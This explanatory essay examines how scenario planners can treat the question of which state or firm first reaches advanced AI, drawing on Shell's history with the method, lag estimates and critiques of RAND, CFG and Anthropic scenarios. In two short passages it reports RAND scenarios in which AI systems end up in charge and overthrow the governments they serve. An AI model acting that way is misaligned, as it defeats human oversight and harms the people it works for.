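# How the Identity of the First Actor to Reach Advanced AI Changes Strategic Scenario Analysis

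## What does it mean to be first, and first in relation to whom?

In scenario analysis, an organisation writes several coherent accounts of the future and tests its plans against each. Governments, think tanks and AI companies now use this method to prepare for AI systems far more capable than today's. Their scenarios differ in, among other things, which state or company develops such a system first. That developer is the first actor, and its lead is the number of months it is ahead of the next developer. Some strategists expect a lead to bring decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose one's will on everyone else, while others expect far less. In either case, a planner who writes "an ally gets there first" has to specify what level of capability the ally has reached and whose ally it is.

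The literature uses several thresholds for advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across most intellectual tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gives the usual loose definition of human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Authors differ on how wide that variety must be and which humans to compare against, so two analysts can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree over whether it is AGI. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A system that did only laboratory research might qualify, while one that matched people at everything might not if it cost too much to run. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expects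 transformative AI by 2028. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all fields.

"Superintelligence" has lately acquired a second, political meaning. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for the whole technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on their September 2026 agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the new term. When Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States leads the world in superintelligence, he was claiming a lead in AI, not announcing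 that the highest threshold had been reached.

### Building, recognition and use

An actor can be the first to build a system above a threshold, the first to be recognised for building one, or the first to put one to use. Suppose an American company finishes a system in March that meets most definitions of AGI, and keeps it in-house for safety tests. In June a Chinese laboratory, unaware of this, publishes a slightly weaker system that also crosses the threshold, with open weights that anyone can download and run. Newspapers and foreign ministries credit China with reaching AGI first, in June. Singapore becomes the first to put such a system to use when its ministries install the Chinese one over the summer and reorganise their work around it before any other government has finished its procurement rules.

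The case is invented, but most of it has a real counterpart in 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Release dates therefore understate the American lead, by about two months on the article's estimate. Developers can also restrict who uses a model. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and chains software vulnerabilities by itself, only to chosen partners. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025.

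Recognition of who is ahead can diverge from measured capability, as it did in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released its model Kimi K3 on the 16th. A day later, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten the best American models in the front-end coding tests of Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences. Within a week, the British and American government testing centres, UK AISI and CAISI, had tested the model on cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 steps for the strongest American models. On a set of 41 real browser vulnerabilities, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. Both results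 can be true, since building web pages and breaking into networks are different skills. But anyone who used the headlines to date the end of the American lead would have been wrong about cyberattacks, the skill that worries defence ministries most.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that such impressions persist because people in Washington treat China's talent, electricity, data and success in spreading AI through the economy as combined evidence that the country is catching up. She says they also mistake ambitions in policy documents for achievements. Very little of this is relevant to which country's best model is better.

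CNAS holds that a state with AGI would not automatically gain dominance. It would have to apply the system to valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, and the attempt could fail. Anthropic considers model quality the most important factor in the contest, but concedes that China could overcome an inferior model by integrating it faster into its economy and security services. CNAS adds that the emergence of AGI may be neither a discrete event nor an observable one. If so, a scenario has to specify which "first" it is about. A scenario about a crisis between states depends on recognition, because rivals act on what they believe, while one about the balance of power ten years later depends mostly on use.

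### Adversary, neutral and ally as relations

Whether a first actor is an adversary, a neutral or an ally depends on which state is doing the analysis. If a private Chinese laboratory crossed the AGI threshold next year, for example, different states could classify it differently.

Washington sees a Chinese laboratory as belonging to an adversary, and official language already reflects this. NIST, the American standards agency, has a page about the Chinese company DeepSeek that lists assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems" among the tasks of its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For planners in Beijing, the same laboratory is on their own side, and their worries are domestic, such as whether the party can direct it and whether foreigners will steal its work.

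The European Union has no ready answer to how it would regard China if China reached advanced AI first. Since 2019 it has described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival at once, without settling which description would take priority in that case. Most member states are also military allies of the United States, so the EU's view would depend partly on how Washington responded.

Commentators call India neutral because it has joined neither Washington's camp nor Beijing's, but that does not make a Chinese laboratory neutral towards India. The two countries have a disputed border on which soldiers died in 2020. They also both belong to BRICS, and The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping proposed a BRICS open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform at the group's summit in New Delhi this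 year. India's defence planners would probably see the laboratory as an adversary, while a ministry that wanted cheap software for schools might see it as a supplier.

"Adversary" also covers a wide range of relationships, and the one between the United States and China changed within that range during 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. In September they agreed on the dialogue and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

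The summit produced mixed signals, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. On the same day, 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were still to come. A day later Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks contained this. An understanding stated only in one minister's television interview is only weakly binding. A working incident channel would be more useful, because a government that suspected its rival of having crossed a threshold could at least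 ask.

### The firm and the state behind it

"China gets there first" nearly always means "a company in China gets there first". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides the candidates into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Anthropic treats all of them as under the control of the Chinese Communist Party, and assumes that if one of them had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American company did, the party would have had first access to it. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls against them, so its account deserves some caution. But the account has some basis, because Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. The law does not settle how fast officials would notice a breakthrough, or what they would want from it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming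 a higher priority for Beijing, but calls the overall approach messy and doubts that AGI guides China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has been listed on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026, and its shareholders presumably want revenue.

If a company is the first actor, a planner has to ask whether its government knows, how quickly that government could take over, who the company sells to, and whether it publishes the weights, since nobody can recall a published model. A government project removes most of this uncertainty because the state has knowledge and command from the start, but it is likely to have a military purpose, and its secrecy makes it harder for others to detect. With a coalition, the planner has to ask who holds the weights, who can veto a use, and whether the junior partners keep their access afterwards. Britain, for example, joined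 the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, but Congress cut off the exchange of information in 1946.

Even a company's nationality can be hard to assign. Google DeepMind is a London laboratory with a Californian parent company, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

### The gap at the end of 2026

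With that qualification about DeepMind, two countries host developers at or near the frontier. According to Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. China has the only other group of well-funded laboratories trying to catch up.

Epoch AI and CAISI express the Chinese lag in months. CAISI does so in its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Press reports more often compare scores. Business Today (2026) took its figure from Stanford University's AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) used one from Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* used one from the ranking firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI also has a figure for open-weight models,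 which is easy to mistake for a measure of the Chinese lag.

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the American frontier on a combined index, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months behind on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models, nine benchmarks | about 8 months behind |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with earlier American models | level with a model about 6 months older overall, 4 months older on cyber tasks |
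| Business Today | Scores of the top American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% apart |
| The Business Times | Best scores on the LiveBench test, September 2026 | 81.1 against 83.4 |
| Tom's Hardware | Best public models on the Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | 47 against 65 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models with best closed models of any country, since January 2026 | 4 months behind |

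The measures in months agree fairly well, and the agreement carries some weight because CAISI runs its own tests, including some it keeps unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI is, however, an agency of one of the contestants. The gaps measured in score vary widely, with about 3% on one ranking and 28% on another in the same autumn. A given percentage gap in score does not correspond to a fixed number of months. GLM-5.2 slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a public test of graduate-level science, 91.4 to 90.9, because nearly every strong model now gets nearly everything right there. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, it scored 41.7 to Opus's 60.7. The Stanford report calls the gap "effectively closed" based on a measure in score, but a gap of that size is compatible with a lag of half a year. Its claim that the two countries have repeatedly traded the lead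 since early 2025 does contradict Epoch, so even which country is ahead depends on the index.

A lag measured in months depends on which models are compared, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Models come out at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. If American models came out in January and June, and a Chinese model released in September falls between them in ability, the lag is eight months counted from the weaker American model and three counted from the stronger. Fitting a smooth trend to each country's models avoids this choice, but it measures the lag against a trend line instead of an actual model.

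The open-weight figure includes American open models and excludes Chinese closed ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4, so it doesn't measure how far behind China is. The latest estimate for China itself is six to seven months, which Tom's Hardware attributes to an Epoch comparison of GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. The nine-month figure in the same article is a projection of what might happen under tighter controls.

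Europe's position is less well documented. Mistral Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index in May 2025. That was about level with an Anthropic model from the previous October and twelve points below OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, which puts Mistral at least half a year behind at the time. A single model from May 2025 is weak evidence of Europe's position at the end of 2026.

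The Chinese lag also depends partly on what American companies do. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on past experience. Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of that through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The estimate rests on scarce evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since made their models harder to copy. If it is roughly right, a Chinese laboratory that depended on distillation would find it much easier to stay half a year behind than to come first, because the leader has no more advanced model to copy.

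## How does scenario planning choose among possible futures?

China's lag in AI could shrink, grow or turn into a lead, and each outcome could coincide with a cautious or a reckless developer, a trade war or a treaty. These combinations produce more futures than a planning staff can study. Scenario planning is mostly a way of choosing a handful of them, and that choice determines which questions planners can answer. If an American developer leads in every scenario, planners cannot learn what difference a Chinese lead would make, however carefully the scenarios are written.

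### From nuclear war to oil

The strategist Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947, according to Farsight's *The eccentric world of Herman Kahn*. The management magazine strategy+business traces scenarios to the short stories about nuclear war that he told there in the late 1940s. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he had no past cases to extrapolate from, but a story at least made the order of events explicit.

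Kahn later took the method to companies. In 1967 two planners from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise he led at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, describes the exercise's two scenarios for the decades to 2000. In one, trade stayed free and multinationals prospered. In the other, producing countries held back supplies and governments intervened everywhere.

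*Scenarios*, the first of Wack's two articles on scenario planning at Shell (Wack, 1985), describes an early failure. For Shell's French company, Wack built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would keep or relax the rules that favoured its national oil companies. Each scenario suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, so nobody was any closer to a decision. Four scenarios for the whole Shell group were no more useful. One repeated the existing plan, and the others varied taxes, growth and the use of coal and nuclear power. Shell's top managers, who regularly risked millions of dollars on drilling, saw nothing in them to act on.

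Wack's team studied the oil-producing countries one at a time. Iran's reserves would start to fall after about five years, so it would do better to raise prices than output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in the bank. No country had both ample reserves and a strong reason to pump them. Whether supply would keep up with demand had looked uncertain, but it was nearly settled. Wack calls this a predetermined element, meaning an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, which lets anyone predict high water at Benares about a week later.

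Shell applied this finding in its 1972 scenarios. One family assumed a supply crisis in 1975 and varied the response to it. A second family showed what would have to be true to avoid the crisis. One scenario in this second family required three miracles: large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers content to run down their reserves, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity. In 1973 Wack added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

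Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, and it took the oil embargo of October 1973 to convince the rest. The crisis also came two years before the date in the scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* treats the story of the scenarios' success as partly a myth that Wack and his followers built up later. It also documents how Shell used the scenarios to persuade Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies still had a part to play.

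The study of the producers is the part worth copying when the question is who leads in AI. An axis running from "America first" to "China first" repeats the French exercise. Planners can use the leader's identity to inform a decision only after working out what that particular government or company would want from the system, and what it could not do even if it wanted to.

### From a decision to four stories

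Peter Schwartz, Wack's successor at Shell, later set out the procedure in eight steps, which the training site Mind Tools summarises. The British Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* teaches a similar one. Suppose Brazil's government must decide in 2027 whether to build its own data centres and models or sign a ten-year contract to use a foreign developer's.

The planners start with the decision, because a factor is worth considering only if it could change their choice. They then list every factor that might change it: the price of chips, American export rules, the electricity supply, Brazilian elections, who leads in AI and by how much, and whether the leader sells access freely.

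Next, planners separate what is already settled from what is still uncertain. Most data centres now under construction will open within a few years. Today's open-weight models will still be available in 2037, so Brazil can count on having at least those, whoever is ahead by then.

The planners rank the remaining factors by impact and by uncertainty. Libarynth's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* describes a version that uses a scale of one to ten. Factors that score high on both are the critical uncertainties. Electricity might score nine for impact but only three for uncertainty, so planners would include it in every scenario rather than use it to distinguish between them.

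Planners use two critical uncertainties, or two clusters of them, as the axes of a grid. The Government Office for Science recommends starting with at least ten uncertainties, writing each as a pair of opposites, and checking that the two chosen axes are independent. Brazil's planners might choose the AI leader's nationality, American or Chinese, and whether it sells access openly or rations it. These axes would not be fully independent, because Chinese laboratories have so far published their model weights more readily than American ones. A scenario in which a Chinese AI leader rations access would therefore need a special explanation.

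The planners then write a story for each quadrant and give it a name that does not reveal their preference. The Government Office for Science advises looking at least five years ahead, and usually ten to twenty. This advice is hard to follow for AI, and the office's own *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, looks less than five years ahead.

Once the stories are written, the planners ask how each option would fare in each of them. The Government Office for Science leaves policy interventions out of its AI scenarios because a story in which the government has already solved the problem can't be used to test a policy. Finally, the planners name signposts, which are observable events that would show which story was unfolding. For example, if a leading Chinese laboratory stopped publishing its best models, Brazil would have reason to revisit the story about rationing.

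The grid is quick and easy to explain, which is probably why it has lasted despite Wack's experience with it. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* warns that the grid tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. A more important defect for comparing leaders is that the writer has to give every factor that is not on an axis some value in each story, and usually picks whatever makes the story coherent. The American and Chinese quadrants may then differ in many ways besides the leader, so a reader cannot tell which difference produced the better or worse ending.

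### Starting from the plan, or from a model

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND set out in 1993 for the US Army, begins with an existing plan. Planners list its assumptions and look for those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning some plausible event could break them within the plan's lifetime. For each one, they choose signposts to monitor, shaping actions to make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions in case it fails.

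If Brazil had already decided to buy from an American company, its plan would assume that the company stays near the front and that the US government keeps allowing the sale. A clause in a trade agreement would be a shaping action, and training civil servants to run open-weight models would be a hedge. The method requires few resources, and planners consider the leader's identity only where the plan depends on it. But it cannot catch an assumption that seems so natural to everyone in the room that nobody writes it down.

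Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND and published in 2003, produces scenarios at the end of the analysis instead of the beginning. Analysts build a computer model and run each candidate policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They score the results, often by regret, and then search statistically for the conditions under which a policy does badly, which become the scenarios. When Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a southern California water agency, they found that its existing plan failed mainly when a drier climate coincided with less imported water and less rain soaking into the aquifers.

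Such a search could answer the question directly for AI. It might show that Brazil's contract fails under any leader with a long lead, and that nationality matters only when the lead is short. But the search needs a model of how a lead in AI turns into economic or military power, and nobody has one that has stood up to testing. If the modeller assumed that adversaries always cut off access, a result showing that adversaries are the problem would just reflect that assumption.

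### Forty-eight cases

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s for problems with too many dimensions to fit on a grid. The analyst lists the factors, gives each a few possible values, writes down every combination, and looks for pairs of values that cannot occur together. An impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it, so the analyst can make about a hundred judgements about pairs instead of many hundreds about whole futures.

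For the first actor in AI, four factors give a manageable example:

- The leader is the planner's own side, an ally, a neutral or an adversary.
- The lead is under 3 months, 3 to 12 months, or over 12 months.
- The developer controls the system or does not.
- Rivals know about the lead or do not.

These make 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 cases. Suppose the planner rules out a neutral state with a lead of over 12 months, because no neutral state is near the frontier. That removes four cases. Suppose the planner also rules out a lead of over 12 months that rivals don't know about, because spies, researchers who change jobs and the electricity use of large data centres would reveal it. That rules out eight cases, two of which were already removed, so 38 remain.

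| Leader | Under 3 months | 3 to 12 months | Over 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own side | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Ally | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Adversary | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| All leaders | 16 | 16 | 6 | 38 |

Both exclusions can be challenged, since logic requires neither. The rule about neutrals makes sense for planners in Washington, Beijing or an allied capital, but a planner in Brasília might class both the United States and China as neutral. If distillation stopped working and the American lead grew to the Institute for Progress's figure of 13 months, Brazil could face one of the cases that the rule excludes.

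The rule about secrecy has a historical counterexample in Britain, which read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine for most of the Second World War without the German command realising it. A better training method might be just as hard to see from outside, since it needs no extra buildings. A large secret lead is also among the most dangerous cases on the list, because rivals would have no reason to prepare for it. A planner who removes it to save time should at least be confident that it is very unlikely. The factor is also incomplete, because it covers rivals missing a real lead but not believing in a false one, as many newspaper readers did after the release of Kimi K3.

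Unlike the grid, the full list has the advantage of containing matched scenarios, which differ in only one factor. The planner can compare all four kinds of leader under eight combinations of lead, control and awareness, and all but the neutral leader under two more. If the best policy is the same for all the leaders compared under one of these combinations, the leader's identity does not matter there.

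Wack would have objected to this. Futurescreening (2015), summarising a study of his private papers, reports his view that changing a single variable is sensitivity analysis, not scenario planning, because variables never change alone in the real world. His objection matters here because a Chinese laboratory could be a year ahead for different reasons, such as having far more chips or a better method. Rivals could respond to the first by tightening export controls and to the second by copying the method, so the two routes lead to different policies even though both occupy the same cell of the table. Matched cases can isolate the effect of the leader's identity, but before basing a policy on the result, a planner has to explain how that leader came to be first and adjust the other factors to match.

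### How one study lost sight of the leader's nationality

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, carried out a much larger morphological exercise between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff began with 25 parameters, each of which could alter a major decision such as where to invest billions, and kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. They excluded a Chinese move against Taiwan because it was too far upstream in the causal chain, and job losses because they were too far downstream. They also excluded decisive strategic advantage because CFG thought it was a likely result of superintelligence.

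The nine remaining yes-or-no statements covered capable agents, automated AI research, guardrails against misuse, reliable alignment, open-weight models, a race between the American and Chinese governments, a binding treaty, and two aspects of the lead. They allow 512 combinations. CFG screened them in pairs and triplets, discarded what it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts.

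CFG sometimes put relevance ahead of plausibility when choosing scenarios. It thought it quite possible that powerful open-weight models would appear without large-scale misuse, but left out that combination because futures with misuse are more useful to policymakers. That choice is defensible in an exercise about preparing for trouble, but anyone who took the scenarios as a representative sample of possible futures would be too pessimistic about open models.

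The treatment of the lead is odder. One parameter is whether any developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and the other is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Neither has a value for a Chinese lead. If a Chinese developer were two years ahead, both statements would literally be true, because an American company that is behind is also less than a year ahead. Yet CFG discarded this combination as impossible in worlds without a treaty. It does look impossible if one assumes that the leader is American. Careless drafting may also be partly to blame, because CFG's explanation of the rule gives the second parameter the opposite meaning, an American lead of at least a year.

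The published version, CFG's *The future of AI*, organises the results along two axes, which are whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or spread among several. This gives five scenarios with two endings each. The leader's nationality appears only as part of the plot. In the Big AI scenario, China falls behind for lack of hardware. In Plateau, a company in one EU country almost catches up with the American and Chinese front-runners. These two scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes and how much money investors put in, so comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of who is ahead.

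This was a reasonable choice for CFG, which worries that concentrated control over AI threatens the sovereignty of everyone who lacks that control, especially the EU. For that concern, the number of leaders may matter more than their nationality. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a Canadian exercise by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, made a similar choice. It built its scenarios from the growth of capabilities, the controllability of the systems, and the number of leading developers and the distance between them. It also includes a scenario with a single controllable superintelligence, and the leader's nationality is not a variable.

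### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

CFG considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to consider each future on its own terms. Planners have disagreed about this since the early days of scenario planning. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), an American school of planners assigned likelihoods, while Newland and Wack insisted that a scenario need only be plausible.

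Opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios worry that managers who learn that one scenario has a 60% chance will plan for that one and skim the rest. The probabilities are also hard to interpret. A story with a dozen specific events has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, and four stories do not cover everything that could happen, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. Advanced AI also has no series of past cases from which to estimate them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include some futures that look unlikely because governments neglect the risks in them.

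A finance ministry cannot decide how much to spend on protection against an adversary's lead without some idea of how likely that lead is. If the scenario writers refuse to give a figure, readers supply their own and never have to defend it. Four scenarios of equal length also look equally likely. Stating a probability lets others check later how accurate the forecasters were.

Wack's team used probabilities, but Wack refused to rank finished scenarios by percentage. He reports that Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each province taken alone, and used this to show how improbable the three miracles were. If there were only three provinces and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all of them would have been 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3%. Calling the supply crisis predetermined also meant giving it a probability close to one.

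Analysts can use robust decision making as a compromise. They first identify the conditions under which a policy fails, then calculate how probable those conditions would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. Officials who cannot agree on whether the chance of a Chinese lead is 10% or 40% may well agree that it is above 5%, which is sometimes enough to choose between the policies.

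Scenario exercises are popular, but it is less certain that they improve judgement. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that the exercises counteract overconfidence and narrow thinking. They are specialists in the method, and the cases they introduce are less favourable to it. In 2006, managers at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that gave commercial companies a role in human spaceflight, and wrote their own in which the centre stayed dominant. Some of the rejected ideas caught on later, according to a study led by someone with three decades at NASA. Among 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios, most gave few details of how they had built them or how the results had informed strategy. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026)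 agrees that many organisations never apply the lessons to their decisions.

Experiments suggest that writing scenarios can either improve or distort people's estimates. In work published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that people who had written scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps if they were overconfident to begin with. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that experts who worked through detailed scenarios found each one so easy to imagine that they raised its probability, until the total came to more than 100%. A vivid account of an adversary's victory in AI could easily lead a defence ministry to overestimate its probability in the same way. One precaution is to divide 100% among broad categories that cover every possibility, such as the four kinds of leader, before anyone writes the scenarios.

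## Do published AI scenarios isolate the effect of who leads?

Since 2023, RAND, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have described futures in which the United States or China comes out ahead in AI. Planners can start from these scenarios to study what a change of leader would do. To isolate that effect, they would have to compare an American-led future and a Chinese-led future that differ only in who leads. Otherwise, the effect of the leader is mixed up with the effects of other differences.

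### Eight futures for AGI

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They drafted a set from the literature and revised it after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it.

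One axis of their grid is whether a single developer leads or several race closely. The other is what AGI does to national power.

| | AGI strengthens the US | AGI strengthens US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

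In the coalition scenario, the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny chips to their rivals. Cold War 2 ends in rough parity, which counts as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear lead. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and rogue states. In The Corked Bottle, an accident leads to a treaty that both great powers quietly evade. The AGI Coup ends with AI systems in charge. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling behind permanently and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan.

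The grid is unusual because its second axis is an outcome. In Shell's early grids, both axes were causes, and the writers worked out what followed from them. Here the writers start from the outcome and supply whatever assumptions lead to it. This suits the exercise's purpose, which is to expose these assumptions so that policymakers can question them. But the scenarios cannot show whether a Chinese lead would harm the United States, because the grid already specifies that it does.

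The best pair of scenarios for comparing leaders is Authoritarian Advantage and The New '90s, which is named after the decade of American dominance that followed the Cold War. The two differ in much more than who leads.

| | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | United States | China |
| What it leads in | Building AGI and using it | Commercial use and integration into society |
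| Size of the lead | Over a year in building, several years in use | Not stated |
| Whom the technology favours | Attackers over defenders | Authoritarian governments over democracies |
| Disruption in the US | Government and companies manage it | Unemployment, disinformation and unrest |
| US economy | Rapid growth | Protectionism and weak growth |

Pavel and colleagues give reasons why AGI might give authoritarian governments an advantage. Dictators often get bad advice because subordinates tell them what they want to hear, whereas an AGI adviser would be loyal and presumably truthful. AGI would also make surveillance more thorough, while privacy laws and public consultation would slow its adoption in democracies. The adviser's loyalty is a large assumption, especially since the AGIs in another of the eight scenarios overthrow the governments they work for.

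Even if AGI does favour authoritarian rule, it would do so no matter who builds it first. China would have the same advantage in The New '90s once it had its own AGI. Automation could also cause unemployment and unrest in the United States under an American lead, perhaps sooner, since American companies would be the first to automate. Putting these conditions only in the Chinese scenario makes the change of leader look more important than it may be.

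Suppose Brazil's planners score their country's prospects at 7 out of 10 in The New '90s and 3 in Authoritarian Advantage. They cannot attribute the four-point difference to China's lead alone, because in Authoritarian Advantage AGI also favours authoritarian governments and Americans suffer unrest and weak growth. They could learn more by writing another scenario that keeps those conditions but has the United States lead. If Brazil scored 4 in that scenario, those conditions would account for three of the four points, and the remaining differences, including who leads, would account for one.

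An earlier draft could have supported a fairer comparison. One of the scenarios shown to the interviewees had a single country or alliance dominating AGI, without saying which, so each country's name could have been inserted in turn and the consequences traced. The final set instead has separate American and Chinese stories, each with its own view of how AGI affects society.

Mushroom Cloud Computing also tells its story only with China behind. Pavel and colleagues say that any power afraid of permanent decline might escalate in this way, and their precedents include the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. But without a version in which the United States is behind, American planners never have to consider what their own government might do in that position.

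The report concludes that investment in American AI leadership is a foundation of several favourable scenarios. That conclusion depends largely on how the scenarios were designed, because the ones it calls favourable assume American leadership and end with the United States stronger. According to the report, it is also unclear whether a technical lead brings a geopolitical advantage, since a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits.

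RAND's previous set of scenarios, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), varied the leader more directly. It sorted four futures by who controls AI: American companies, the US government and selected partners, Chinese organisations, or an international public-private consortium. Separating American companies from the American state is useful, since a change of controller within one country could matter as much as a change of country. But each scenario covers different consequences. The scenario led by American companies deals with data-gathering and disinformation, the Chinese one with military alarm in Washington, and the consortium one with safe economic growth. The paper doesn't cover how a Chinese lead would affect disinformation, or whether American companies' progress would alarm Beijing.

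### A long American lead or a short one

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 vary the size of the American lead, but the United States has the best models in both. In the one the company hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American laboratories release in 2028. In the one it warns against, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic's introduction to the paper mentions China "even overtaking America", but this doesn't happen in the scenario itself.

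The two scenarios differ in more than the size of the American lead. When the lead is long, American companies adopt AI quickly and sell it to most of the world. When it is short, China adopts AI faster at home, its military hackers penetrate more foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread cheap models through poorer countries. China could do some of this with models two years behind, so comparing the scenarios doesn't show how much of China's gain comes from the narrower gap.

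Anthropic also argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. Its two scenarios don't test this claim, because the most advanced AI is American in both. The scenario with the short lead counts somewhat against the claim, because the United States builds the best models but China gains influence through price and distribution.

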